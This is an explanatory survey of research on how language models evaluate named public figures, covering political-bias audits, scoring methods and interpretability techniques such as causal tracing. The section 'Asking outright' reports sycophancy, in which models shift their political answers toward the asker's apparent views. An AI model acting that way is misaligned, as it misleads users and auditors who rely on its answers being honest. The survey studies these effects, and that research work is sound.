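# Locating, auditing and editing a language model's attitudes toward named people

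## What counts as an attitude toward a person, and where a model could hold one

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. When a user asks about a public figure, the answer often includes praise or blame as well as facts such as dates and offices held. A model's attitude toward a person is its own favourable or unfavourable evaluation of that named individual, as shown in its outputs or internal computations. Researchers want to know whether such an attitude is located in an identifiable part of the network, as facts about a person appear to be, and whether changing it there would affect anything else. Few experiments test this directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from work on facts, general sentiment or political leaning, and applying it to attitudes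 toward people requires inference.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a fixed survey almost every day from July to November 2024. Among other questions, they asked which candidate was the most "trustworthy", "decisive" or "controversial", using 27 descriptions in all. The models most often associated Donald Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and frequently associated Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable".

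That may reflect coldness toward one politician and warmth toward the other, but the words are not equally good evidence of attitude. An admirer of Trump could call him divisive, "corrupt" is an accusation about disputed events, and "honorable" is little more than praise. The question also forces a comparison. Cen and colleagues scaled each candidate's score against the others', so the figures cannot show whether a model rates everyone highly or no one. They found that the candidates, including Joe Biden, scored about the same on "weak", despite extensive coverage of Biden's age and health. They suspect a guardrail, a restriction the developer added deliberately.

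### The model's own view, and what passes for it

The same survey asked for each candidate's position on election issues. The answer to such a question is an attributed opinion, a view that the model ascribes to the person. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) covers 2,178 such opinions, held by 261 public figures, each paired with a question about what the figure thinks on some issue. A model could answer every question correctly without revealing how it rates the figure. Attributed views and the model's own evaluations are harder to separate when one answer contains both, such as an answer that reports a senator's vote and calls it reckless. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) labels such answers sentence by sentence. One label covers facts and reports of other people's views, another covers the writer's own value judgments, even hedged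 ones, and a third covers greetings and disclaimers. A separate prompt in that work distinguishes a neutral text, which deliberately balances perspectives, from a text with no evaluative position. This distinction matters for politicians because a model may give balanced answers out of trained habit and still hold an evaluation of the person.

A model's attitude toward a person also differs from its estimate of what the public thinks of them. A model can call Harris compassionate and predict that she will be unpopular without contradicting itself. On 23 September 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the survey, predicted that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably. In practice, a model's attitude may influence its forecast. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared the forecasts of nine model configurations with five polls.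 All nine overestimated Harris's favourability, by 10–40%. The errors for Trump were smaller, 5–10%, and their direction depended on the poll. A favourable attitude toward Harris that raised the forecasts would produce this pattern, but so would training text that came disproportionately from people who liked her. A question's wording can also make it unclear whether the answer reflects the model's attitude or its estimate of public opinion. One of the survey's questions asked for the ten adjectives "most commonly associated with" a candidate. Cen and colleagues treat the answers as evidence of the model's internal beliefs, but taken literally the question is about reputation.

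The tone of the text a model reads is also distinct from the text's stance toward a person. A tweet mourning an admired senator is sad but favourable to the senator, while a gleeful tweet about the same senator's defeat is happy but unfavourable. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) tested this difference on 2,390 tweets about politicians, which human readers had labelled as supportive, opposed or neither. Three models matched those labels best when the prompt asked for stance toward the politician, less well when it asked for "sentiment", and worst when it asked for emotional valence. A researcher who used the sentiment prompt to collect opinions should expect to get at most about two-thirds of them right. Burnham uses "valence" to mean the emotional colour of a text, but work on attitudes needs a broader sense of the word, meaning how positive or negative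 an evaluation is. *Handle with CARE* (2026), which examines how well models imitate the reactions of online communities, places attitude one level above tone. It treats attitude as a combination of valence and stance toward a target, and tone as only the observable signal.

A model's attitude toward a person can also affect how it reads a text about them. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) gave models the same sentences with different politicians' names inserted and asked for the sentiment toward the person named. The labels shifted toward negative for far-right politicians and toward positive for politicians on the left. Because only the name changed, the difference has to come from what the model associates with it.

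Refusals are also weak evidence of an attitude toward a person. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a test of ten commercial models by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, some models declined to write a protest flyer against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders. The same models wrote the flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles III. This does not show that they like Xi. When models advised against protesting a repressive government, they often cited the legal and physical risk to the protester, not any merit in the government. The Oversight Board also warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour, so asking a model why it refused will not settle whether it holds an attitude toward the leader.

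None of this requires a model to feel anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a philosophical paper on how words inside a model relate to things outside it, argues that models contain stable numerical structures for people, facts and evaluations, and that these structures affect behaviour without being human memories or conscious attitudes. Psychologists also distinguish explicit attitudes, which people state, from implicit ones, which indirect tests reveal, but this distinction may not apply to models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) put direct and indirect questions about a Dutch street variety to humans and to models. The models' two sets of answers matched more closely than the humans' did, perhaps because both kinds of question elicit the same learned associations. A difference between a model's results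 on two tests is therefore weak evidence that it has a hidden attitude distinct from its stated one.

### The parts of the machine

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, so an unusual surname may take three or four of them. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. The list that the model has computed for a token at a given layer is the token's activation there. Every layer adds two corrections to it:

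*h*(new) = *h* + *a* + *m*

Here *h* is the activation as it enters the layer, *a* comes from attention, and *m* comes from the feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so what the model computed at an earlier name can reach the word "she" or the last word of a question. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Many researchers think it supplies much of the factual content, partly because of causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run to find which ones make the model produce the fact again. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

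A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes new activations for each text. The location of an attitude can therefore mean either the weights that produce the evaluation or the activations that represent it while the model runs.

A direction is a line in the space of possible activations along which one property varies. To find how far an activation lies along a direction *w*, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up:

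*w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

If some direction tracked valence, activations for an admired person would score high on it and activations for a despised person would score low. Such a direction may not exist, and if it does, it may not represent the same thing at every layer.

Pretraining on raw documents produces a base model, which continues text and tends to ignore instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often on feedback from humans or other models, to produce the assistant that people talk to. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) treats the two models separately because their political slant differs markedly. Separating them is also useful for asking whether an attitude comes from pretraining or fine-tuning.

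### Why an evaluation makes a poor fact

Research on locating and editing knowledge usually treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Kamala Harris, born in, Oakland). The subject and relation together determine one correct object, regardless of who asks. This makes it easy to test whether the model produces "Oakland". Editing has an equally clear goal, which is to replace Oakland with another city.

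An evaluation written in the same form, such as (Kamala Harris, is, admirable), loses most of what matters, starting with its degree. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), which studies how rewording a statement changes a model's stance on it, collects 30 answers to each prompt. Each answer is a digit *d* from 1 to 7, which the formula *s* = (*d* − 4)/3 converts to a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 as the midpoint. Resampling the 30 answers gives a confidence interval. The statements in that study are not about named people, but the same method would suit statements that are. An attitude would then be a spread of answers with a centre, and an edit that moved the centre by a third of a point might count as a success.

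An attitude also has no single right object, since "admirable", "ambitious" and "divisive" can all fill the slot at once and no reference work lists the correct one. Treating neutrality as the correct value doesn't solve this. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that neutrality is itself culturally and ideologically defined, so they compare models with one another rather than with a neutral standard. Anyone who edits an attitude therefore has to choose the target and defend the choice, whereas someone correcting a birthplace can look it up.

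Evaluations also depend on reasons. Attributed opinions fit the triple better than evaluations do, but even for these, *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* notes that models often give long explanations and supporting evidence, unlike when they answer simple factual questions. If an edit changes only the verdict, the model may call a minister honest and then list the minister's convictions for bribery.

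Finally, the evaluation can depend on who is asking. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary audit from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), sent identical election questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 Americans just before the midterms, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The shift is small and concerns parties more than individuals. It seems to lie in what the answers emphasise, since CITP found no substantial difference in tone, so checking only for warm or cold words would probably have missed it.

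A fact has the form *o* = *f*(*s*, *r*), where the object *o* depends on the subject *s* and the relation *r*. An evaluation is closer to *v* = *g*(*p*, *c*), where *v* is a valence, *p* is the person and *c* is everything else that affects the valence, including the question, the language, the user and the developer's instructions.

### Three places the attitude could come from

The disagreement is over what happens inside *g*. Under the storage hypothesis, the model stores its evaluation with the person's name. Pretraining text contains thousands of judgments about a famous president, and the model would store a summary of them in its weights, much as it stores the president's birthplace. Reading the name would then be enough to retrieve that summary.

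Under the computation hypothesis, the model works out its evaluation of a person when a question calls for one, rather than retrieving a stored verdict. It stores facts about the person (party, offices, scandals) and, separately, a general good–bad scale that it uses for politicians, restaurants and films. To evaluate the person, it retrieves some of the facts and places them on the scale.

According to the character hypothesis, the attitude belongs to the assistant. Fine-tuning gives the assistant a character with habits of praise and caution, and the prompt can adjust or replace that character. The person's name merely triggers a habit that covers many people. An example would be a model that refuses requests for flyers against one class of ruler.

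| Test | Storage | Computation | Character or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the activations at the name, before any question | Valence is already there | Facts are there; valence appears later | Valence depends on earlier instructions |
| Give an invented person the same record | Little or no attitude | Much the same attitude | Whatever the character's habits dictate |
| Change one important fact about the person | Attitude stays | Attitude moves | Attitude moves only if the fact triggers a habit |
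| Compare the base model with the assistant | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Change the persona, or who is asking | Little change | Little change, unless other facts come up | Large change, for many people at once |
| Edit the weights that respond to the name | Only this person's evaluation changes | Evaluation changes only if the facts do | Little change |

The evidence so far tends to fit more than one column. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* replaced politicians' names with made-up ones that preserved gender, birth year and country of origin, and concluded that political attributes drive most of the bias, while non-political ones contribute some. This could mean that the model computes its attitude from stored facts or that it retrieves a stored verdict, because a made-up name cuts it off from both. The missing control is an invented politician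 with the real one's party and record written into the prompt. The same work found that models treat Joe Biden and Kamala Harris almost alike, with a similarity of 0.9. Shared facts would explain this, but so would newspapers having written about both in similar terms.

The comparison of base models with assistants partly supports the character hypothesis. Rozado scored the sentiment of generated text about 290 public figures and found that assistants wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones. Base models leaned the same way, but much more mildly. If the result holds, assistant training amplifies a slant that was already present after pretraining. However, base models often ramble, and Rozado allows that this incoherence may make their slant look smaller than it is.

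Comparing a model's answers across languages can't easily show whether its attitude is attached to a person's name or depends on context. Buyl and colleagues found that the same model evaluates political figures differently in different languages, which suggests that context matters. But a name in Chinese characters and the same name in Latin letters are different tokens, and a model could store a separate verdict with each. The Oversight Board came close to a cleaner test, because its prompts named some leaders and referred to others only by office, such as "the President" or "the King". If the attitude is attached to the name, the two wordings should give different results, unless the model infers the person from the office. The Board did not analyse that difference.

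Mixtures are possible, and perhaps more likely than any pure case. A model might have a stored verdict on a president, work one out for a county commissioner from the few facts it has stored, and express both through an assistant persona that softens whatever it writes about living politicians. Different people would then need different edits. An edit at the president's name could also remove the stored verdict but leave the model's attitude unfavorable, because the model can work out the verdict again from the facts that remain.

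## Measuring the attitude from what the model writes

Before researchers look for an attitude inside a model, they need a way to score it from the model's output. To train a probe to read valence, they need examples of people whom the model rates warmly or coldly. To learn anything from activation patching, they have to measure how the output changed. To judge an edit, they need scores from before and after, and an estimate of how much the score varies without an edit. If reordering the questions shifts the score by 0.3, a shift of 0.2 after an edit may not be due to the edit.

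Errors in the score also affect later work that uses it. If a score partly reflects the politics of whoever seems to be asking, a probe trained on it may learn to detect those politics and still look accurate. Even a good score can't show whether the model stores its evaluation, works it out, or expresses the assistant's habits. It also can't show whether the evaluation is warranted.

### Description first, rating second

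Buyl and colleagues infer a model's opinion of a person from how it describes them, without asking for it directly. They start with an ordinary request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Then they open a new conversation with the same model, paste in its description as something that "someone wrote", and ask what the writer probably thinks of Snowden. The model has to choose one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers convert to equally spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Snowden's leaks, the espionage charges, his asylum in Russia and the split in public opinion, and then rated its own text "neutral".

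They arrived at this wording by trying variants on 200 people and keeping the one that produced the fewest unusable answers. Models often refused requests for a moral evaluation, and they refused less when the text seemed to come from a stranger. A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a prompt measures attitude well, but Burnham's experiment with tweets gives the wording some independent support, because models matched human readers best when asked about stance.

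The full run covered 3,991 politically relevant people and 19 models, each tested in whichever of the six official UN languages it supports. With 77 pairs of model and language and one description per person for each pair, this produced 307,307 descriptions. GPT-4o compared each one with the person's Wikipedia summary, and Buyl and colleagues discarded 14.26% because the model had refused or described someone else. Baichuan, a Chinese model, described one Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist known for work with dogs, and a content filter blocked Gemini's description of Jeffrey Epstein. After two more rounds of filtering, 257,417 descriptions remained. The gaps may not be random, and if filters mostly block notorious people, the data will be missing some of a model's most negative attitudes.

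The results appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. Prompts in Chinese produced relatively favourable portrayals of people with pro-China positions, and prompts in Russian did the same for people critical of the West. Answers in English, French and Spanish closely resembled one another. Models from Western developers portrayed people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably, while models from Arab countries portrayed them relatively unfavourably and differed most from the rest. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive values more than the others did, and xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

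The sharpest contrast in attitudes toward individuals was between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. Because the two groups differ in both language and developer, the comparison can't show how much each contributes. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

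The method is weaker for studying one person in one model. Each score rests on a single description and a single label, so there is no way to tell a real attitude from a chance result. Each model also rates its own text, so a low score could come from harsh writing or from a harsh reading of mild writing. Buyl and colleagues considered having every model rate every text but found it too expensive. It would be affordable with a few dozen people and a handful of models.

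The person's record is a more serious problem. An accurate biography of Heinrich Himmler will read as hostile, whoever wrote it. This matters less when comparing two models' descriptions of the same person, because the record is the same. But a search inside a model depends on comparing one model's descriptions of different people, where differences in their records matter a great deal. A probe trained on these scores might learn to detect crimes and wars instead of the model's attitude.

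### Same sentence, different name

A researcher can remove the model's freedom to choose facts by giving it a fixed text to classify. For *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, the researchers took 450 sentences from European news, divided equally into negative, neutral and positive toward the person mentioned. They rejected sentences that gave away the original subject, such as one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with the Social Democrats, and wrote male and female versions of the rest. They then inserted the names of 1,319 politicians and collected nearly 25 million sentiment labels from seven models in six languages.

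A model that ignored the name would give a sentence the same label every time. To measure how far a model departs from this, they calculate its inconsistency, *IC*:

*IC* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *H*(*Y*ᵢ), where *H*(*Y*ᵢ) = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *m* is the number of sentences, *Y*ᵢ is the set of labels that sentence *i* receives across all the names, and *p* is the share of names that receive a given label. *H* is the entropy of the labels, a standard measure of how mixed they are. Suppose that a model labels one sentence neutral for 1,055 of the 1,319 names (80%), negative for 198 (15%) and positive for 66 (5%). With natural logarithms, the entropy is

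*H* = −(0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.15 ≈ 0.61 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Entropy here ranges from 0, when every name gets the same label, to ln 3, or about 1.10, when the three labels are equally common. The published formula doesn't give the logarithm's base, and with base 2 the same sentence would score 0.88, so anyone comparing new results with the published ones should first check which base the code uses.

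Swapping the negative and positive shares in the example would leave the entropy *H* at 0.61, so inconsistency shows that names affect a model's labels but not whom the model favours. To measure that preference, the researchers averaged the labels for each politician. The Italian anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone scored +0.14, John F. Kennedy +0.13 and Jacinda Ardern +0.12. Donald Trump scored −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28, Joseph Stalin −0.34 and Adolf Hitler −0.81. This test looks better at picking out cold attitudes than warm ones, because the most admired people are barely above average while the most disliked are far below it.

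The researchers treat every change of label as an error. This is too strict, because a reader who learns that a sentence about bringing down a government refers to Hitler has good reason to read it differently. But accuracy rose slightly in most cases when the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones, so on average the real names seem to have caused more errors than they prevented.

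The models' political slant, which also favoured centrists and disfavoured the mainstream right, was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in larger models. In Arabic, Llama 3-8B showed no significant coldness toward far-right politicians, but the larger Llama 3-70B did. Larger models were also more consistent across languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which tested seven open models on policy statements, likewise found that larger ones moved toward the libertarian left. Interpretability research often starts with small models because they take less compute to study, but a small model's attitude may be too weak to find.

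Politicians with similar politics received similar labels. The cosine similarity between their lists of labels was 0.92 for Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, and 0.89 for Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Jeremy Corbyn. The paper calls these figures correlations, but a correlation would subtract each list's average before comparing the lists, and cosine similarity does not. Any two politicians will score fairly high, because a plainly positive sentence gets a positive label with most names, so the differences between pairs are more informative than the scores themselves. In English, the politicians fell into two blocks, roughly leaders of liberal democracies and leaders with authoritarian tendencies.

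### What a made-up name controls for

Replacing the real names with fictional ones that GPT-4 invented removed most of the political slant. The remaining slant came largely from the demographics that the fictional names preserved. Female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. Since about 90% of the far-right politicians were men, gender alone could account for a little of their lower scores.

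The fictional names also give a rough idea of how large a score must be to be meaningful. Their scores ranged from −0.057 (Vladimir Antonov and János Sárközi) to +0.036 (Talita Ribeiro), so a politician's score of −0.05 would be indistinguishable from a fictional person's. Trump's −0.23 is about four times as far from zero as the most extreme fictional score.

Vladimir was overrepresented among the lowest scorers, perhaps because the name is associated with Vladimir Putin. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found this kind of leakage in GPT-2 XL. Given only the word "Donald", the model continued with "Trump" 71% of the time. Even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was 34%. Texts that began "Donald is a" had an average negativity of 0.55, against 0.33 for all names. GPT-2 is very old, so these percentages are weak evidence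 about current models, but a control name should still not include a famous person's distinctive first name or surname.

### Asking outright

Asking the model direct questions, as in the election survey by Cen and colleagues, takes the least effort of any method. The main weakness of this method is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's apparent views.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models' political answers depend on who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, using the Political Compass Test as well as a political quiz and survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For the survey questions, they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. They kept the questions the same and changed only the opening line. One version began, "As a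 conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another presented the asker as a progressive Democrat. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, changing the asker reversed the result. In a follow-up with 30 of those questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model's answer is closer to Democrats' (range of six models) | How often the model thinks the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
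|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The Republican opening moved the model's answers about eight times as far as the Democratic one, measured by their distance from the answers of each party's supporters. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audit prompt isn't neutral, because the model already assumes an asker who wants left-leaning answers. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses, often citing the multiple-choice format. Introducing the asker as a university AI auditor changed the share of Democratic answers by no more than five percentage points.

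A single sentence about the asker can reverse an audit's conclusion, whatever the mechanism, but parts of this explanation are weaker than the result itself. A model that already gives Democratic answers to three-quarters of the questions has more room to move right than left, which could produce some of the asymmetry without any assumption about the asker. The opening line could also work as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but they argue that it can't be the full explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (*r* = 0.80). That correlation rests on only six models, and both quantities it compares depend on the starting position.

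These questions were about policy, so applying the result to named people is an inference. A simple check would be to ask how trustworthy a senator is and change only the opening line. Real users may also cause smaller shifts than such blunt announcements do, as they did in CITP's audit of ChatGPT accounts. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran a Brazilian version with 21 models, pairs of opposing statements, and a user whose politics were left-wing, right-wing or unspecified. They kept only the pairs that independent judge models unanimously sorted into left and right, which is a sensible precaution for anyone writing new test items.

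Free descriptions may be less affected by this problem, since "Tell me about Edward Snowden" doesn't look like a poll question. Buyl and colleagues did not vary who was asking, so their data can't be used to test this.

### Stable answers can still mislead

Chatbots can give much the same answer to a direct question every day for a month. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 actions of the last four US administrations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. They scored each action from −5 to +5 for its effect on the US population over 50 years. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. Two configurations scoring the same action on the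 same day gave it opposite signs only 4.3% of the time.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five configurations were versions of Claude. The scores also don't measure an attitude toward Obama or Trump, because the prompt asked for the consequences of each action, judged on its own merits, and Claude Opus 5 helped choose the list of actions. A model with no attitude toward Trump could still give his actions low scores because it predicts they will do harm. A better test would attribute the same hypothetical action, such as an invented tariff, to Obama in one prompt and to Trump in another, and check whether the score changes.

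Vasilyev's figures for noise are more useful here than the averages. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day, with identical prompts, differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of that extra difference to the order of the items, which changed daily, because a day's news could hardly change the verdict on a decision made years ago. Different models usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

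Some changes in the scores came from the companies. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its scores shifted on exactly those days. Both versions of Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. The chat interface showed little or no sign of these changes. Researchers who look inside a model need its weights anyway, so they can avoid this source of error by taking their baseline from the same downloaded copy, which doesn't change.

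An answer that is stable over time can still depend on who is asking. Vasilyev started a fresh chat for each run but never varied the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their questions and found that most answers stayed the same from run to run, yet the answers changed when the asker's politics did. Repeating a question measures how noisy the answer is, but it can't reveal a bias present in every run.

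Asking several kinds of question can reveal more. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldPOLL, a set of 4,600 social media posts by politicians from ruling and opposition blocs in 23 countries. For each post, a model answers five multiple-choice questions about its own stance and writes both a reply and a comment to go with a repost. The multiple-choice answers count only if at least four agree and none takes the opposite side. The researchers then compare them with the stances in the reply and the comment, and drop the post if any stances conflict or no two match. Most models tended to support the remaining posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party.

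WorldPOLL measures a model's stance toward what a post argues, not its attitude toward the politician who wrote it. A model might dislike a prime minister but agree with the prime minister's post about hospitals. The filter also removes cases in which the stance depends on the wording, and these may be the people or topics on which a model has a weak or mixed attitude. Any study that uses the filter should report how many cases it removed. Finally, a second model classifies the stance of the replies and comments. Human checkers agreed with it on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments, a sample so small that its true accuracy on comments could be anywhere from about 64% to 90%.

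### A recipe for a baseline

Each method fails in its own way, so the safest baseline combines them. For an attitude toward one person in one model, the following should be enough:

1. Choose the controls along with the person. Include real people with a similar office, party, country and amount of press coverage, and several invented names with the same gender, age and nationality. Add an invented person whose record, written into the prompt, matches the real one. If the model is as cold toward that invented person as toward the real one, the record probably explains the coldness.
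2. Use free descriptions, name substitution and direct questions. Have at least two other models rate the descriptions. Keep the three scores separate at first, because a disagreement between them is informative. Warmth that appears only in answers to direct questions may be sycophancy.
3. Write ten or more paraphrases of each prompt and shuffle the order of the items. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used 11 paraphrases of each statement, in 14 languages. A few languages will do for a single person, but report them separately, since an average could hide a model that is warm in English and cold in Russian.
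4. Repeat the direct questions with no stated asker, a left-wing one, a right-wing one and an apolitical one, such as a student doing homework. Report the range as well as the average.
5. Subtract the controls and calculate an error margin.

For the last step, let *s*(*p*, *w*) be the score of person *p* under wording *w*, and let *c*(*w*) be the average score of the controls under the same wording. With *n* wordings, the baseline is

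*A*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*s*(*p*, *w*) − *c*(*w*)]

Suppose a senator scores an average of 0.20 below the controls over 20 wordings, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across wordings. The standard error is 0.15/√20, or about 0.034, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±0.07. The sample size should be the number of wordings, not the number of answers. Running each wording a hundred times would produce 2,000 answers and a much smaller margin, but that margin would apply only to those 20 wordings.

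A person is worth studying in the model's internals if their scores fall outside the range of the invented names on at least two of the three methods. Training a probe also requires people whom the model rates near zero, who should be about as famous as the others. Otherwise the probe may learn to tell well-known names from obscure ones.

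## How facts about a person are located, and what a location proves

The main methods for locating what a model knows about a person were developed on simple facts, such as which sport an athlete plays.

### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One prompt template in their dataset yields "LeBron James plays the sport of", which a model should complete with "basketball". Tracing that fact takes three kinds of run:

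1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally. The researcher saves the activation at every token and layer, and notes the probability of "basketball".
2. **Corrupted run.** Before the first layer, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that stand for the tokens of "LeBron James". The model can no longer tell whom the prompt is about, so the probability of "basketball" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, lets the model finish, and checks how far the probability recovers.

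The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. A prompt of 7 tokens in a model with 48 layers needs 7 × 48 = 336 restorations, and the results form a map with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Two differences summarise it:

total effect = *P*(corrupted run subtracted from clean run) = *P*clean − *P*corrupted

indirect effect = *P*restored − *P*corrupted

Suppose the probability of "basketball" is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring the layer 15 activation at "James" raises it to 0.50. The total effect is 0.80, and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.40.

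Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. They then restored the outputs of the feed-forward networks (MLPs) and of attention separately at the name. The MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a person as the model processes the end of the name.

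Maps for individual facts are less regular than the average map. When the model had to say where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", so the model may have guessed from the French title. A model might similarly show an attitude in response to "Sheikh" or "Dame" without recognising the person, so a trace would need a control with the same title and an invented surname.

Where a fact appears to be located also depends on how the researcher corrupts the name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with a comparable one of the same length instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, the clear peak that noise had produced around layer 16 nearly vanished. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches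 with ordinary text, but they call their evidence tentative. In some arithmetic tasks, however, swaps gave the sharper peak.

The layer where tracing locates a fact also depends on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring these methods, tracing three phrasings of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are a few examples, not averages, but they are reason enough not to infer a fact's layer from a single prompt.

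### From the name to the answer

A trace shows which activations matter but not what the model does with them. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues worked out a sequence of steps by which GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J recall a fact. They did this by disabling parts of the computation and seeing what failed.

First, in the early and middle layers, the model enriches the name by adding information associated with the person to the activation at the name's last token. Geva and colleagues ranked words by how strongly that activation promotes them. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top words included "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while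 switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, the relation ("plays the sport of") travels to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Blocking this route lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Finally, in higher layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched name. Blocking attention to the name there lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of queries, the model's answer was the word that attention promoted most strongly in at least one layer. The extraction is selective, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words that the name's activation favoured.

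This sequence suggests testing the storage hypothesis against the computation hypothesis at the enrichment step, which should load a verdict along with the sport and the team if the verdict is stored, but not if it is computed. Geva and colleagues' results can't be used to distinguish the two hypotheses, because their measure counts distinctive Wikipedia vocabulary and leaves out common words. A favorable verdict on Montana, in words such as "good" or "great", could have been present without raising the score.

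In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the familiar MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs did. The study used only 100 facts, and the four models it presents in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the result is a reason to search attention as well as MLPs when tracing an attitude in Qwen.

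Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process the name. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let a few chosen layers process Merkel's name and gave the layers in between the activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", those layers didn't need to process Merkel's name. In this example, the model needed layers 4 and 8 to process it, and almost no other layers.

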